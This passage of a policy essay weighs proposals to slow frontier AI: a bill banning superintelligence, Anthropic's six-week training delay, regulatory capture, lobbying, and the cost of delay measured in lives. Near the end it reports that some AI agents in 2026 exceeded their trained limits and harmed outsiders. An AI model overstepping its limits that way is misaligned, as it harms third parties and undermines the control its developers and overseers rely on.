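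The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Common Dreams quotes Sanders as saying that someone racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Such a ban has to restrict development before a model becomes superintelligent, because a test can confirm superintelligence only in a model that has already been built. The temporary pause would help with that. The bill's sponsors would also need to specify which abilities count, since AI already surpasses people at some tasks but not others.

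The bill is only a proposal, and an American law would not bind China. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, which may improve the chances of a law on frontier AI, but Trump could veto it. Public pressure has so far produced federal bills and hearings but no binding federal limit.

### Would the strongest companies write the rules?

Some critics suspect that the companies want regulation because it would protect them. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape the rules in its favour. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar charge in November, saying that rules written for laboratories with large legal teams would let established firms keep newcomers out.

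Amodei answers that his law would exempt smaller companies. That would protect a start-up only until it reached the frontier, when it would have to meet the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor. The economist Alex Tabarrok points out in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI in public and are wary of the industry. His point applies well to the essays, which anyone can read and attack, but less well to lobbying.

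Le Pogam's other objection is harder to answer. He noticed that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. An agency with the power to block any frontier model could favour a friendly company, punish a critic or keep the best systems for the state. The usual remedies are courts, published reasons and a right of appeal, which governments already rely on when they license drugs and aircraft. But these remedies slow decisions, and a year-long appeal would be little use to a company whose model goes out of date in four months.

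Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear an agency that is too weak. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably what a model might do, so approving models one at a time could legitimize dangerous work. If they are right, better auditors would not be enough, because nobody yet has a good test for them to apply. This is a reason to prefer a general limit on capability, at least until such tests exist.

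### Those who would not slow down

Other opponents reject the whole idea. Alberto reports that Trump answered the September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep an American monopoly. The newspaper had some grounds for this, since Amodei wanted to restrict China's supply of chips while coordinating with it on safety. Both replies treat the lead in AI as more important than its danger. Two governments that think this way will struggle to trust each other's offers of restraint.

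Companies have also endorsed pacing while continuing to release models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was among those who supported Amodei in September. Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The releases show how little a statement of support commits anyone to, but they do not show that Google was reckless, since it may have tested each model carefully.

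The best moral argument against delay is that sick people would wait longer for cures. Amodei writes in the September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose AI will lead to a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year. If the cure came six weeks later, about 11,500 more people would die. But the delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe killing all eight billion people by more than about 1.4 in a million. Even if AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, a reduction of about 0.09 percentage points would be enough to offset a six-week delay.

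These figures support delay only if delay makes a catastrophe less likely. It might not if companies waste the time or a careless rival takes the lead. The figures also won't persuade someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is practically zero, because that person sees every week of waiting as a pure loss.

### Restraint on a company's own word

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, the largest in history according to UA.News. Eleven days later, Amodei announced the delay. A new listing gives a company more reason to keep growing, but also a reason to look responsible. The shares were up about 8% early on the day of the essay, so investors were not alarmed, but one morning's trading has too many possible causes to show more than that.

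The delay is hard for outsiders to measure because only Anthropic knew the original starting date. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is reasonable if the company really would have started in November. Smaller research projects continued during the delay and will recover part of the lost time. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At double speed, six weeks of work achieves what used to take twelve, which could make up for the whole delay.

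METR's researchers could check some of this, since they were already inside the company when training was due to begin. But Mowshowitz says the laboratories have not given evaluators as much access as employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's claims are open to the same doubt. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September halt came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure and did not say how long the halt lasted.

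A company's lobbying may be a better guide to what it will accept than its public statements. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research organisation, praised the November essay but said that Anthropic had backed only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, that bill was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models except in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. After the draft leaked, one of the company's senior lobbyists promised to revise it. Amodei now says that federal law should in most areas leave states free to go further, and that he will make passing such a law one of his top priorities. The leak seems to have done more than the company's principles to change its position. As a test, Bullock proposed writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

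### What slowing down leaves unsettled

In an argument known as the "Four As", the speed of AI is only one of the issues that people have to settle. Slowing down leaves open who has access to AI, who has authority over it and how its benefits are distributed. For example, a company that stops releasing new models to the public may keep using them itself, which widens the gap between its staff and everyone else during the pause. Anthropic says it also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, which narrows the gap but leaves the decision with the company.

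Both November proposals leave authority unsettled. Amodei would give it to an agency whose powers and limits he only sketched, while Altman and Brockman wanted society to decide how far AI should exceed people but did not describe how it would decide. The proposals barely cover how to distribute the gains from AI. Someone who loses their job to AI in 2029 instead of 2028 gains a year's wages but no share of the income AI generates afterwards.

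Delay can still help, because legislators can use the time to settle these other matters, just as Polanyi thought that slower enclosure gave country people time to find other work. But even a successful slowdown could end badly. Altman named the concentration of power in a few hands as one of the two great dangers of AI, alongside the loss of human control, and a rule that slows everyone equally leaves the leaders ahead.

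### Beltramini's prediction

Beltramini predicted that neither developers' ethics nor ethics built into machines would succeed in governing general AI. The evidence best supports his prediction about machines. Developers tried to train their models to keep within limits, but in 2026 some agents exceeded those limits and harmed outsiders. Beltramini attributed such failures to the machine's freedom to ignore its norms, but the incidents do not establish that machines have this freedom. Faulty training or a badly secured test could produce the same behaviour, and engineers can correct both. Even Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, though solving most of them would not be enough if a single failure could be irreversible.

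The evidence about developers is mixed. Beltramini would have expected Anthropic's February decision and Google's run of releases. The pauses count against his claim that reason no longer limits action, since people stopped profitable work they judged too dangerous to continue. Incidents and self-interest explain much of OpenAI's restraint. Anthropic's six-week delay is a better counterexample because, by its own account, nothing had gone wrong, but it is a small one and needs independent confirmation.

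The record gives less support to Beltramini's claim that technological culture pursues power for its own sake. The companies say they have not done more because they cannot tell what their rivals are doing, and both have asked for common standards that would bind them too. Rivalry explains the February decision, the complaint about comparable standards and the reactions in Washington and Beijing without any theory of how Western culture has changed. A defender of Beltramini could still say that the companies only want to secure the power they have, and the October draft is some evidence for this.

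His warning that other people can remove a programmer's safeguards is already true of models whose weights anyone can download, and no company's pause changes that. Nobody can yet test his prediction about the release of an unrestricted general AI, or his claim that every limit eventually fails. Amodei said in November that no AI could yet build its successor without people, though one might be able to in the near future. Proof would come only with the release itself, so governments and companies have to decide how far to trust this part of the prediction before they have evidence from experience.
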